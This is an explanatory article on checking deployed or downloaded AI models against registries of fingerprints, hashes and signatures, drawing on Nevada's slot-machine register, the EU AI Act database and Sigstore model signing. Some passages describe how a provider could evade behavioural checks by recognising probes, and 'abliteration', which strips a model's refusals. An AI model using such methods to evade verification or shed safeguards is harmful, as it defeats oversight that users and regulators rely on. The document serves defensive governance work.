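# Checking deployed AI systems against a registry of verified fingerprints

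## What a fingerprint registry is and what a lookup can tell you

A registry of verified fingerprints is a database of AI systems that someone has examined. Each entry pairs a fingerprint, a compact identifier taken from the system, with a record of what the examiner found. A system should give the same fingerprint every time, and no two systems should share one. Someone who later encounters a deployed system can take its fingerprint and look it up to learn whether this is the system in the record. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins et al., 2023) proposes a registry of this kind for people who receive a model's predictions and want to know whether the model is still the one an auditor approved.

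Suppose an auditor spends three months examining a language model that drafts hospital discharge summaries, finds that it rarely invents a medication, and enters the model in a registry. A year later, a hospital pays a company (the provider) for a service that, according to the contract, runs this model. The hospital sends text to the provider's endpoint, a network address, and gets text back. It never sees the model itself, so it can't directly check whether the service runs the model the auditor examined.

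Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a provider can change the system behind a public model name without changing the name. The name in a contract therefore doesn't establish which system is deployed. Their example is GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made it unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed the update within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

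A fresh audit would settle the question, but audits are expensive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) loosely estimate that a light audit of a leading AI developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one that lasts for months costs $1 million or more. No hospital will pay that much to check an invoice. A registry is attractive because one party pays for the examination and many others reuse it.

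### The four steps

The auditor first enrols the system by taking its fingerprint at the time of the examination and entering it in the registry with the findings. The term "enrolment" comes from biometrics, the automated recognition of people by face, finger or voice. The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) calls the quality and representativeness of this first reference crucial to later success, and warns that variation in them can contribute to recognition errors. The auditor therefore needs to take the fingerprint from the exact configuration under examination, not from a test version that the developer has since replaced.

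A year later, the verifier fingerprints the deployed system using the same method. The verifier may be the hospital or a firm it hires.

The verifier then looks up the new fingerprint in the registry. The hospital is testing a claim that the system is a particular model, so the verifier only needs to compare the fingerprint with that model's entry. A regulator who finds an unnamed medical chatbot has no such claim to test and must search all the entries.

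A lookup ends in a match, a non-match or, if the method allows it, a doubtful result that calls for another try. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) describes what a regulator would do next. After a match, the regulator would retrieve the stored evaluation instead of repeating it. After a non-match, the regulator would treat the system as new, examine it and enrol it.

### What the fingerprint has to cover

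A language model is a large file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training sets the weights, which determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. Ordinary software surrounds the weights. It puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of the hospital's text. It may also fetch documents, filter inputs and outputs, and give the model tools such as a search engine. It also sets the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice of words is.

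An auditor's findings depend on a system's configuration as well as its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "configuration drift" for when a new tool, a looser filter or a different routing rule changes what the system does while the weights stay the same. Richardeau and colleagues cite earlier work in which raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed benchmark scores by as much as 10%.

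So somebody has to decide what counts as "the system", and both a narrow and a broad definition have drawbacks. If the registry covers only the weights, the hospital will get a match even after the provider has deleted the instruction never to guess a dose. If it covers everything, each software patch counts as a new system that nobody has examined. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists what a model registry should store, and how anyone would verify it, as unsolved questions.

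### Exact fingerprints

The simplest fingerprint of a file is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Suppose a model has five weights: 2, 7, 1, 8 and 3. A toy hash starts from zero. For each weight in turn, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the weight, and keeps only the remainder after division by 997. The result is 977. Changing the first weight from 2 to 3 changes the result to 279. The auditor can store "977" in place of the model, and anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation.

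The toy hash has a flaw, because the weights 2, 7, 1, 7 and 34 also give 977, and finding such a match by hand takes only a few minutes. Real hash functions fix this. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015), the specification for US federal agencies, describes their purpose as detecting whether a message has changed since someone computed its digest, or hash. NIST, the US standards institute that publishes the specification, calls the functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same digest, or a message that matches a given digest. Any change to a message will almost certainly change its digest.

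Comparing hashes shows only whether they match, so it can't distinguish a copy with one altered bit from an unrelated model.

The hospital has no file to hash. The provider could send a hash with every answer, but registered hashes aren't secret, so a provider running a different model could copy one. Something has to tie the hash to the computation that produced the answer. Attestation or a commitment could do this, though both need the provider's cooperation. Attestation is a statement signed by a chip about which software and data it has loaded. A commitment is a published string that binds the provider to one model without revealing it, and it has to be accompanied by a proof that the answer came from that model.

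### Behavioural fingerprints and their errors

Without that cooperation, the hospital can only examine the model's answers. A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical summary of how a model answers chosen questions, called probes, and the verifier can produce it without seeing the weights.

FLIPS, a method by Richardeau and colleagues, relies on language models being bad at producing random sequences. The verifier asks the model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the reply to zeros and ones. A program then computes 57 statistics from each reply, 31 of them from a standard test suite for random number generators. Each configuration (a model with a particular system prompt, temperature and other settings) departs from randomness in its own way, and a classifier trained on the enrolled configurations picks the best match. The team enrolled 237 configurations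 of 25 models. With 32 replies from the system under test, FLIPS identified the right configuration 77% of the time, provided that configuration was enrolled.

Replies vary from one request to the next, so two behavioural fingerprints of the same system are never quite identical. The verifier therefore scores how similar two fingerprints are and counts any score above a set threshold as a match. This can produce a false accept, where a different system passes as the registered one, or a false reject, where the registered system fails to match. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer on biometric testing, suggests that a good setting for a phone would unlock it for a random stranger once in 10,000 tries and lock out its owner once in 100,000.

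A false accept rate that is low enough for unlocking a phone may be too high for searching a registry. If each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false accept, and the comparisons are independent, a search through 1,000 entries has a nearly 10% chance of producing at least one accidental match. The hospital is less likely to get an accidental match than the regulator, because it has a single claim to test, while the regulator must search the registry to identify the unnamed chatbot.

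How far to trust a non-match depends on how common real mismatches are, as well as on the error rates. The Computer Science and Telecommunications Board's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), a brief on the National Research Council's study, gives the example of a dormitory door that wrongly refuses one resident in 1,000 and wrongly admits one outsider in 1,000. If no outsider ever tries the door, every refusal is a mistake. If one attempt in 1,000 comes from an outsider, about half of the refusals are mistakes. Confidence in a refusal approaches 99.9% only when outsiders make at least half of the attempts.

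The FLIPS results show the same effect on AI systems, with far higher error rates. With 10% of the configurations left out of the database, the method flagged 41% of the samples from those configurations as unseen, and only 23% of all its flags were correct. This implies that it also flagged roughly 15% of the samples from enrolled configurations. If one service in a hundred had been unseen, the same rates would have made about 97% of the flags false. Nobody knows how many providers serve something other than what they name, so the hospital cannot make this calculation for its own case. It can treat a single behavioural non-match as a reason to look again, but not as proof.

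### What a match and a non-match mean

If the hospital gets a match, it has learned that the service is the same as the system on record, as far as the fingerprint can show. Whether that system is safe depends entirely on the audit. Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim that a system has some property into two assertions: that someone evaluated a configuration and found the property, and that the system now in use is that configuration. A lookup tests only the second. The auditor may have missed something, or may have tested only English notes while the hospital writes half of its own in Spanish. The record may even report serious problems, in which case a match is bad news. The National Research Council likewise warns that biometric systems measure similarity, and that a match doesn't guarantee that the details attached to a person's record are correct.

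A non-match has more possible causes. The provider may be serving a cheaper model under the registered name, which is substitution. It may have changed the named model or the software around it without saying so, which is tampering. It may have fixed a harmless bug. It may be running a model that no auditor ever enrolled, possibly a better one. Or the registered system may be running unchanged and the verifier failed to recognize it, which is a false reject. Ristea and Mavroudis regard unannounced changes as normal maintenance that need not involve deception or negligence, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns that systems may change more often than anyone audits them. If they do, and the fingerprint is strict enough, the hospital would see non-matches most of the time and soon stop reading them.

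Searching the whole registry can narrow down what a service is running. In the FLIPS tests, the enrolled configuration nearest to an unseen one differed from it in a single attribute 91% of the time. Often that attribute was the system prompt or the quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. The test database held many close variants of every model, so a search of a real registry may do worse. Still, the hospital might learn that its service looks like the registered model with something altered. It would then need to ask the provider, or have the service examined again, to find out whether the change matters.

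### Approved lists and banned lists

The hospital consults a list of approved systems. A regulator might instead keep a list of systems that failed their examination and that nobody may offer to patients. The comparison is calculated the same way for both lists, but a dishonest provider wants a false match against the approved list and wants to avoid a true match against the banned one. The Computer Science and Telecommunications Board calls people who try to do these things impostors and identity concealers, respectively.

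With an approved list, the dangerous error is a false accept, so the verifier should require a close match. With a banned list, it is a false reject, which lets the banned system through, so the verifier should allow a looser match and tolerate more false alarms. Hashes work very well for approved lists because, in practice, no other file will match. They work poorly for banned lists because any change to the file produces a hash that is not on the list.

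Much of the research on behavioural fingerprints has another purpose, catching stolen models, and its methods are designed to ignore modifications. Richardeau and colleagues tested one such method, LLMmap, on models modified by "abliteration", an edit to the weights that disables a model's learned refusals. LLMmap generally identified the edited version as the original. That is useful to someone looking for copies of a banned model, but for the hospital it is the worst kind of false accept.

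### Where the scheme can fail

FLIPS assumes an honest provider and compares its method to a licence plate. A criminal can forge a plate, but forgery takes effort and carries risk, and plates work well enough for most traffic. The comparison is a little generous, because a police officer can read the plate of any passing car, whereas a provider receives every probe and decides what will answer it. Ristea and Mavroudis accept that a provider able to recognise the probes can defeat a behavioural check. They suggest publishing some probes, keeping others secret, and regularly replacing the secret ones. If the published probes give a match and the secret ones do not, that is a sign that the provider has adapted to the test.

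The people who run the scheme also need oversight. Whoever oversees a flow of information gains knowledge and power that someone else must then oversee, which Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. A transparency log is a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. It makes a registry harder to tamper with secretly, but it doesn't protect against an entry that was false from the start.

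| Point of failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The examination | The auditor missed a fault, and every later match passes the mistake on. |
| The registry | Someone alters an entry, or enrols a system with false findings. |
| The verifier | The party that runs the check is careless or dishonest. |
| Parts not covered | The weights match, but the prompt, filters or tools have changed. |
| A fingerprint too coarse | Two systems that differ in ways that matter get the same mark. |
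| A recognisable check | The provider answers the probes with the registered model and other users with another. |
| A later change | The provider alters the system after the verifier has finished. |

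## Official registers: Nevada's slot machines and the European database of AI systems

Nevada keeps a register of slot machine programs, much like the register of AI models the hospital would want. A gambler can't see the program that decides whether a bet wins, and can't work out the odds from an evening's play. So a laboratory examines the program once, the state records its hash, and an inspector can later check whether a machine on a casino floor still runs it. European Union law provides for a database of AI systems it considers high-risk, but does not require entries to contain a fingerprint.

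### How Nevada enrols a program

A state statute, NRS 463.305, requires the Nevada Gaming Control Board, which regulates the casinos, to keep a list of approved gaming devices. A manufacturer that wants a device on the list first takes it to an independent testing laboratory. Under the Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), the laboratory must report the SHA-1 hash of each relevant file as it will appear after installation, along with the version numbers and the configuration it tested. It must also state, under penalty of perjury, that the product meets the state's rules. The Board's technical staff then review the submission, some devices go through a trial in a casino, and in most cases the Board's chair then approves the device, according to the Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026).

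The laboratory must also attest that the source code it reviewed produces materially the same software as the production version. Reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write, but a slot machine runs a compiled version that people can't easily read. Without the attestation, a manufacturer could show the reviewers fair code and ship a rigged program, and the register would then accurately identify the rigged program. Similarly, if an AI auditor tests a model through the developer's endpoint and the developer supplies the hash of a weight file, someone has to establish that the endpoint was running that file.

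SHA-1 is an old hash, and in 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A casino still can't forge a match to a program that someone else wrote, because nobody has shown how to find a second file with the same hash as a given one. But a dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare a harmless program and a rigged one with the same SHA-1 hash, and submit only the harmless one. The regulation allows the chair to approve a different method.

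The regulation also defines which parts of a slot machine count as "the system". A control program is any software that affects the result of a wager, and a manufacturer needs approval to change one. New artwork or sound generally needs no approval, unless players rely on it to understand the game. This line is harder to draw for AI, because one sentence in a system prompt can change what a model writes about a dose.

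### Checking a machine on the casino floor

The Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require each machine to authenticate its programs whenever the power comes on, the game resets or someone opens the door, and to block any program that fails. Servers that supply games to many machines must repeat the check at least once every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. Each machine must also run a check on demand, so an inspector can request the hash of the installed program.

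A rigged machine could simply display the registered hash, just as a dishonest AI provider could. The standards make this harder by requiring on-demand checks to offer HMAC, which mixes a key into the hash calculation so that the same program gives a different result for each key. If the inspector picks a new key, the machine can't reuse an old result. It would have to store a copy of the approved program and compute the result from that while running a different program. The standards also require the machine to search its rewritable storage for programs and data that shouldn't be there, which would include such a copy. However, both defences run on the machine being checked, and a sufficiently thorough cheat could disable them. Attestation by a chip is an attempt to put the check outside the control of whoever might be cheating.

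The inspector needs a copy of the approved program to know the right answer for the new key. The hospital could not run the same check on a commercial AI model because the developer will not hand over the weights, so someone else would have to hold them.

Casino staff can look up a result with the Board's *Hash Verifier*, which computes a file's hash, or accepts one typed in, and reports whether Nevada has approved the program. The Board tries to update the database every week, so a program that loses its approval might still pass until the next update. The Board licenses the tool only to the casinos and other businesses it regulates, so gamblers cannot use it to check a machine.

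A program can also match its registered fingerprint and still contain errors that the laboratory missed. An article on the website of the National Indian Gaming Commission, a US federal regulator, describes a series of errors in one program of a video poker suite that the manufacturer IGT released in 2002. The errors got past laboratory testing and source code review, spread into 99 programs in thousands of machines, and apparently went unnoticed until a gambler found them in 2009. Throughout those seven years, a hash check would have correctly shown that the machines were running the programs on record.

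### The inspector who rigged the inspection

Ronald Dale Harris was one of only five people who reviewed electronic games for the Board in the early 1990s, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, 'Fixer' and a woman are in 'Black Book'*. The Board's field agents connected laptops to slot machines to check that they were working correctly, and Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, it installed the cheat, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. From then on, the machine would pay out a jackpot to a player who bet a particular sequence of coins.

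So the inspectors' own equipment tampered with the machines, and agents unknowingly carried it from one machine to the next. An earlier Las Vegas Sun report, *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*, gives a compatible account of the allegation, saying that Harris's program altered the computer chips inside the machines. The charges concerned three casinos in northern Nevada. The Las Vegas Sun's *Defendant in slot-cheating ring gets probation* reports that an accomplice hit a rigged $9,000 jackpot at one of them, Fitzgeralds in Reno, in September 1994.

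Harris came under suspicion because of keno, a kind of lottery, in New Jersey. Regulators required manufacturers to hand over their games' source code, which even the casinos buying the games couldn't see. Harris used a keno game's code to predict which numbers it would draw. In January 1995 an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City, asked for cash and had no identification. State troopers went with McNeal to his hotel room to get his identification and, the Review-Journal recounts, saw Harris there with a portable computer and literature about keno.

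The Board fired Harris within days. By October it had worked out how the slot machine scheme operated and sent the details to the state attorney general, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology*. The newspaper credits Rex Carlson, who ran the Board's games laboratory until 1995, with uncovering the scheme. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating in August 1996, and in January 1998 a judge in Reno sentenced him to seven years in prison. He also accused colleagues of wrongdoing, but a letter in the Las Vegas Sun on behalf of the attorney general's office called those allegations unsubstantiated. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in rigged jackpots, but they counted only winnings that appeared on federal tax forms and said nobody knew the real total.

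Harris could read the games' secrets and change the tool that tested them. An AI registry would create jobs with similar access. Suppose one employee of the firm that checks the hospital's service knows the secret probes and maintains the software that scores the answers. That employee could sell the probes to the provider or make the software report a match regardless of the answers, and the hospital would see only the reported match.

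One precaution is to fingerprint the checking tool itself. Someone other than its author can enrol the approved version, and agents can compare their copy with it before each use. A second is to separate duties. The Board changed its internal controls after the arrest, and its current standards require at least two people to be present for anyone to get administrator access to a game server. A third is to give the tool no power to change what it inspects. A behavioural check is safer in this respect than the agents' laptops because it only sends questions to an endpoint, so it can produce a false result but can't install anything. An auditor who logs in to the provider's servers to hash the weights runs a risk closer to the one Harris's agents faced.

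Roedel (2018) reported that Nevada also fined an outside laboratory, Gaming Laboratories International, which had to test systems that analyse casino revenue. According to the state's complaint, the company helped the developer improve parts of the system and then certified that it had passed, without performing the independent evaluation. A settlement allowed regulators to inspect the company three times a year. Even if a hash in the laboratory's report was accurate, anyone who looked it up would have been relying on an evaluation that never took place.

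The current regulation includes several rules meant to prevent this. Laboratories may not help design the products they certify, and the Board must approve their test methods in advance. An employee hired from a manufacturer must wait a year before testing anything they worked on there. The Board can enter a laboratory at any time. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar rules for AI, with disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

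### What the European database records

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to register certain high-risk systems before selling them or putting them into service. The Act calls the company that develops a system, or markets it under its own name, the "provider". "Developer" is clearer here because that company may not be the one that runs the endpoint.

Annex III of the Act lists the uses in question, including screening job applicants, scoring credit, deciding who gets public benefits and assessing students. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section of the database that the public can't see. A developer that concludes its system falls under a listed use but poses no significant risk must still register the system and summarise its reasons. Public authorities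 that use a listed system must also register that use.

The hospital's discharge summaries are probably not on the list. Emergency triage is, so suppose the hospital also buys a system that ranks incoming patients by urgency. Annex VIII sets out what the developer must enter:

- its own name and contact details, and the system's trade name
- the system's intended purpose, with a short description of its inputs and how it operates
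- whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled, and in which member states
- the declaration that it complies with the Act, any certificate from an outside assessor, and the instructions for use

None of these identifies the exact model. The closest is a field, alongside the trade name, for "any additional unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace the system. A conscientious developer could put a hash there, but a product number would also seem to satisfy the wording, and so might a label that the developer chooses, like the system_fingerprint that OpenAI has attached to its models' answers. The Act requires developers to document the system's version, but in technical files that they keep for the authorities and that the hospital can't look up.

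The European entry also rests on a different kind of examination from Nevada's, because for most of the listed uses, including triage, the developer assesses its own compliance. Even if a hospital matched its system to the entry, it would learn only that the developer vouches for the system.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Whether an exempt system has changed therefore matters legally as soon as the rules start, but there may be no registered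 hash to help establish this.

### What counts as a change

A developer in the EU must assess a high-risk system again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Suppose the triage company replaces its model with a cheaper one that misses more heart attacks. If the original assessment did not plan for the swap, and accuracy falls far enough to affect compliance, the modification is substantial. If the cheaper model performs just as well, the modification may not be substantial. The developer makes this judgement first, and an outsider may never learn that the model changed. The company has to keep its database entry up to date, but the trade name, purpose and list of countries can all stay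 the same.

Nevada, by contrast, treats any change to a control program as a modification, whatever its effect on players, and the manufacturer needs written approval before making it. If a fault or a cheat makes a change urgent, the chair can approve it orally, and the manufacturer has 15 days to file the paperwork. A hash is well suited to enforcing this rule because any change to the program changes the hash.

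The European test is better because it concerns a change's effects, such as missed heart attacks, which matter to patients in a way that altered bits do not. But an authority can apply it only after learning that something changed. A hash in the European database would let the authority detect changes, provided someone could obtain a trustworthy hash of the running system to compare with it. The law could keep its present test for deciding which changes need a new assessment.

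### Proposals for a registry of audited models

Bluemke and colleagues propose something close to this combination. Their registry would list models, audits and findings, which the European database mostly omits. It would also support cryptographic checks on the system in use. One check would show that the expected data had gone into the model, and another that a prediction had come from a particular model in the registry. The purpose is to solve what they call the edit problem, which is that whoever holds a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell.

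Their framework could also help guard against another Harris. They suggest cryptography that requires several parties to agree before anyone can use or change the information, and methods that let an outsider confirm that a test ran correctly without seeing the confidential data behind it. With such checks, one dishonest employee could not secretly rewrite the test. The checks would be much harder to build than a rule that two people must be in the room, and they would not catch a laboratory whose staff all agree to skip the work.

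Neither the brief proposal nor *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which also considers a public registry of audits, specifies what mark an entry should carry. Legislators who decide on the other fields first may end up with a registry like the European database.

### When models change faster than auditors can work

The main objection to all these proposals is that an audit takes months and a model may change next week. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts the premise and warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If every update needs a new audit, either updates slow drastically or most deployed systems have no valid entry.

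Nevada chose to slow the updates. This is tolerable for slot machines partly because reviewing a change is cheap. The Board charges $1,800 per component for the first four hours of reviewing a modification and $200 an hour after that, plus the laboratory's fees. An AI audit costs far more. More importantly, a reviewer can compare a slot machine's old and new source code and concentrate on the lines that changed. Retraining a model can alter billions of weights at once, and nobody can tell from reading the changes which behaviour they affect. The reviewer has to test the model again and can't be sure in advance which tests are safe to skip.

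A rule that forbids unapproved changes would also delay good ones. OpenAI's quick reversal of its GPT-4o update, for example, was good for users. An emergency procedure like Nevada's would allow a reversal like that, and so would a rule that lets companies restore a version already in the registry. The emergency procedure would help less with the steady flow of small improvements that aren't emergencies.

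The European approach of planning changes in advance helps a little more. A developer could describe the updates it expects to make, and the auditor could examine the limits they must stay within. This works for a new list of drug names but poorly for a new model, because the developer learns how the model behaves only by testing it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each audit finding come with the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically recheck things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and would review major releases and serious incidents as they happened. Automated monitoring would cover what changes quickly, including the endpoint's behaviour and the configuration of the software around the model.

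This seems the most workable of the answers, and it gives the fingerprint a smaller role. "The system still has this fingerprint" becomes one of the finding's assumptions, and a mismatch suspends the finding until someone has investigated the cause. This doesn't make auditors any faster, but the hospital could learn that an auditor examined its model in March, that the fingerprint matched until June 12, and that nobody has examined the version it has used since. It could then decide whether to keep using the service for discharge summaries while it waits for an explanation.

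## Checking downloaded model weights: signatures, hashes and the nearest known model

Suppose the hospital stops renting its model and runs one on its own computers. It can download the weights from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where many developers publish weights for anyone to download. The hospital then has a file to hash, which it lacked when it could only send text to an endpoint. It still has to get the correct hash from someone it trusts.

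OpenSSF Model Signing is a standard way for developers to publish that information. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version in April 2025 with Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. A specification followed two months later.

### One model, from release to loading

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the scheme on Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model from IBM. The model is a folder of files: some hold the weights, one describes the architecture, and others define how text is split into the pieces the model reads. The signing program hashes every file and lists each file's location and hash in a manifest.

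The developer then signs the manifest. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. One signature covers the whole folder. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights of one version with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid.

Keeping a signing key secret for years is hard, so OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a public service that lets developers sign models without a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the signature to that account. The certificate expires soon after the developer has signed one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in Rekor, its transparency log. The developer publishes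 both next to the model, with a proof that the log contains the entry.

Before loading the model, the hospital runs a verification program and specifies whose signature the model should have. The program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. In Red Hat's demonstration, the untouched model passed, but the program reported a signature mismatch after someone deleted the configuration file.

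The check covers only the files in the folder. Prompts and tools that the hospital adds later need a separate check, and a verified file on a disk doesn't prove which model a computer has in memory.

### How the log exposes a changed entry

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. For a log with eight entries, it hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs to produce four hashes, then two, then a single one called the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

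Anyone can save today's root and tomorrow ask the log's operator for proof that the new tree contains the old one intact. The operator can't provide that proof if someone has removed or altered an entry. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes a program that makes this comparison automatically, and calls such logs tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof because nothing physically prevents the operator from changing the data.

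The tree also makes it quick to prove that an entry is in the log. To check the third of eight entries, the hospital needs only three other hashes: those of the fourth entry, the first two entries together, and the last four together. It combines these with the third entry's hash and checks whether the result matches the published root. For a log with a million entries, 20 hashes are enough.

A dishonest operator could still show the hospital one version of the log and everyone else another. Independent witnesses can detect this by comparing the roots they receive. In *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore announced a redesigned log and promised to build witnesses into it.

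The log can't keep out false entries, but it lets the owner of a signing identity spot misuse, as Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains. A thief who signs a model as IBM leaves a public record that IBM can find. But IBM has to be watching the log, and the hospital may load the model before IBM notices.

### What a valid signature doesn't stop

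Attackers have already used a stolen signing identity on ordinary software. In May 2026 they released malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA, a project that sets standards for building software securely, reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that the attackers took a login token from the memory of a build machine and used it to sign through Sigstore. The signed records were indistinguishable from real ones. SLSA adds that the build platform didn't meet the isolation requirements of the security level it claimed. That is a fair defence of the standard, but a valid signature still didn't protect people who installed the malicious packages.

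A developer can also unknowingly sign a bad model. Google says that signing protects users only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's work on AI, mentions interns who sabotaged each other's training runs. If nobody notices such sabotage before release, the damaged weights will carry a valid signature.

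The third problem is a look-alike name. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text, which a hospital might want. On May 7 HiddenLayer found a fake version on Hugging Face named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word and included an added program, loader.py, that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, a figure HiddenLayer thought the attackers had probably inflated. Hugging Face has since disabled access to it, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026).

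A signature check that named OpenAI as the expected signer would have caught the copy if OpenAI had signed the original. A check that accepted any valid signature might not have, because an impostor can sign with its own account. A registry lookup would also have worked if the entry contained a manifest for the whole folder, since the malicious program wouldn't match any hash in it. Comparing only the weights could have failed, because a copy with OpenAI's genuine weights and a malicious loader would have matched.

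Other look-alikes are altered versions of the model itself. Maruseac says security researchers have uploaded malicious versions of Meta's Llama models to Hugging Face to show that a familiar name isn't enough reason to trust a model.

### Who signs and who checks

Some hubs now sign models themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signed models carry a badge, and users can check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate. The catalogue includes a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, but the signature on it is NVIDIA's, so the hospital would be trusting NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

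OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, which Google owns, automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity, checked the signature and displayed the result. Only authorised people could sign for an organisation. By July 2026, Maruseac was describing signing at upload and verification as part of how Kaggle works. Signing makes it hard to upload a model under Meta's name, but an account with a similar name would also get a valid signature, so users still have to read the name carefully.

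IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to verify versions up to 4.2 through Sigstore, and versions from 5.0 on through a conventional certificate from DigiCert. Red Hat explains that only Sigstore signatures come with a log entry. NVIDIA's instructions also use a conventional certificate. A hospital that follows either company's current instructions can detect altered files, but it gets no log entry and so lacks the log's protection against a stolen key.

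Signature checking lags behind signing. PyTorch and JAX, the software in which most developers build and run models, don't yet check signatures, though Maruseac hopes they will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails. Tools such as Ollama, which automatically download a model the first time someone uses it, don't yet check either. For now, a user generally has to trust a hub's badge or run the verification program by hand.

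OpenSSF is also working on a second version that would put other signed claims in the same file, such as a model's test score or a statement that it is a quantised copy of another model. The file could also hold a signed statement from an auditor, so the hospital would receive something like a registry entry along with the model.

### Why a converted model has no matching hash

Many people who download a model don't run the version its developer signed. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. So volunteers and companies quantise popular models and upload the smaller copies.

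Suppose four weights are 0.12, 0.31, −0.24 and 0.47. A quantiser might choose a scale of 0.1 and store the whole numbers 1, 3, −2 and 5, which stand for 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. The model will behave almost as before, but the file is different, so its hash won't match any that the developer signed. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that proves only who made it. A dishonest converter can also sign a doctored copy.

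To check a converted model, an outsider can repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare hashes. This works well for other software. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, came out identical in tests that built them twice under different conditions. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face for GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. For 148, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only the details of the conversion software were missing.

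Those details matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps two digits and calculates 1.1 × 1.3 + 0.13. If it rounds after multiplying and again after adding, it gets 1.5. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.6. Real chips differ in the same way, depending on how the program was compiled. The quantiser tries many scales and picks the one with the smallest error, so a tiny difference in rounding can make it choose another scale and store different numbers.

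Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed more detail than usual. Using only the published descriptions, they reproduced one. They then added two missing details, the rounding setting and a list of which parts of the model the publisher had stored with more bits. With these, seven of the eight matched exactly on a standard PC processor. The eighth came from an older release of the conversion program, and they never found the settings that produced it.

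Calibration data caused another problem. Some quantisers first run the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model with the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished file. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration results, not just the sample text.

### Finding the nearest known model

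If exact comparison fails, the hospital can look for the known model that the file most resembles. In April 2026 Cisco released a free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit, with a database of fingerprints of about 150 base models, the ones that others adapt.

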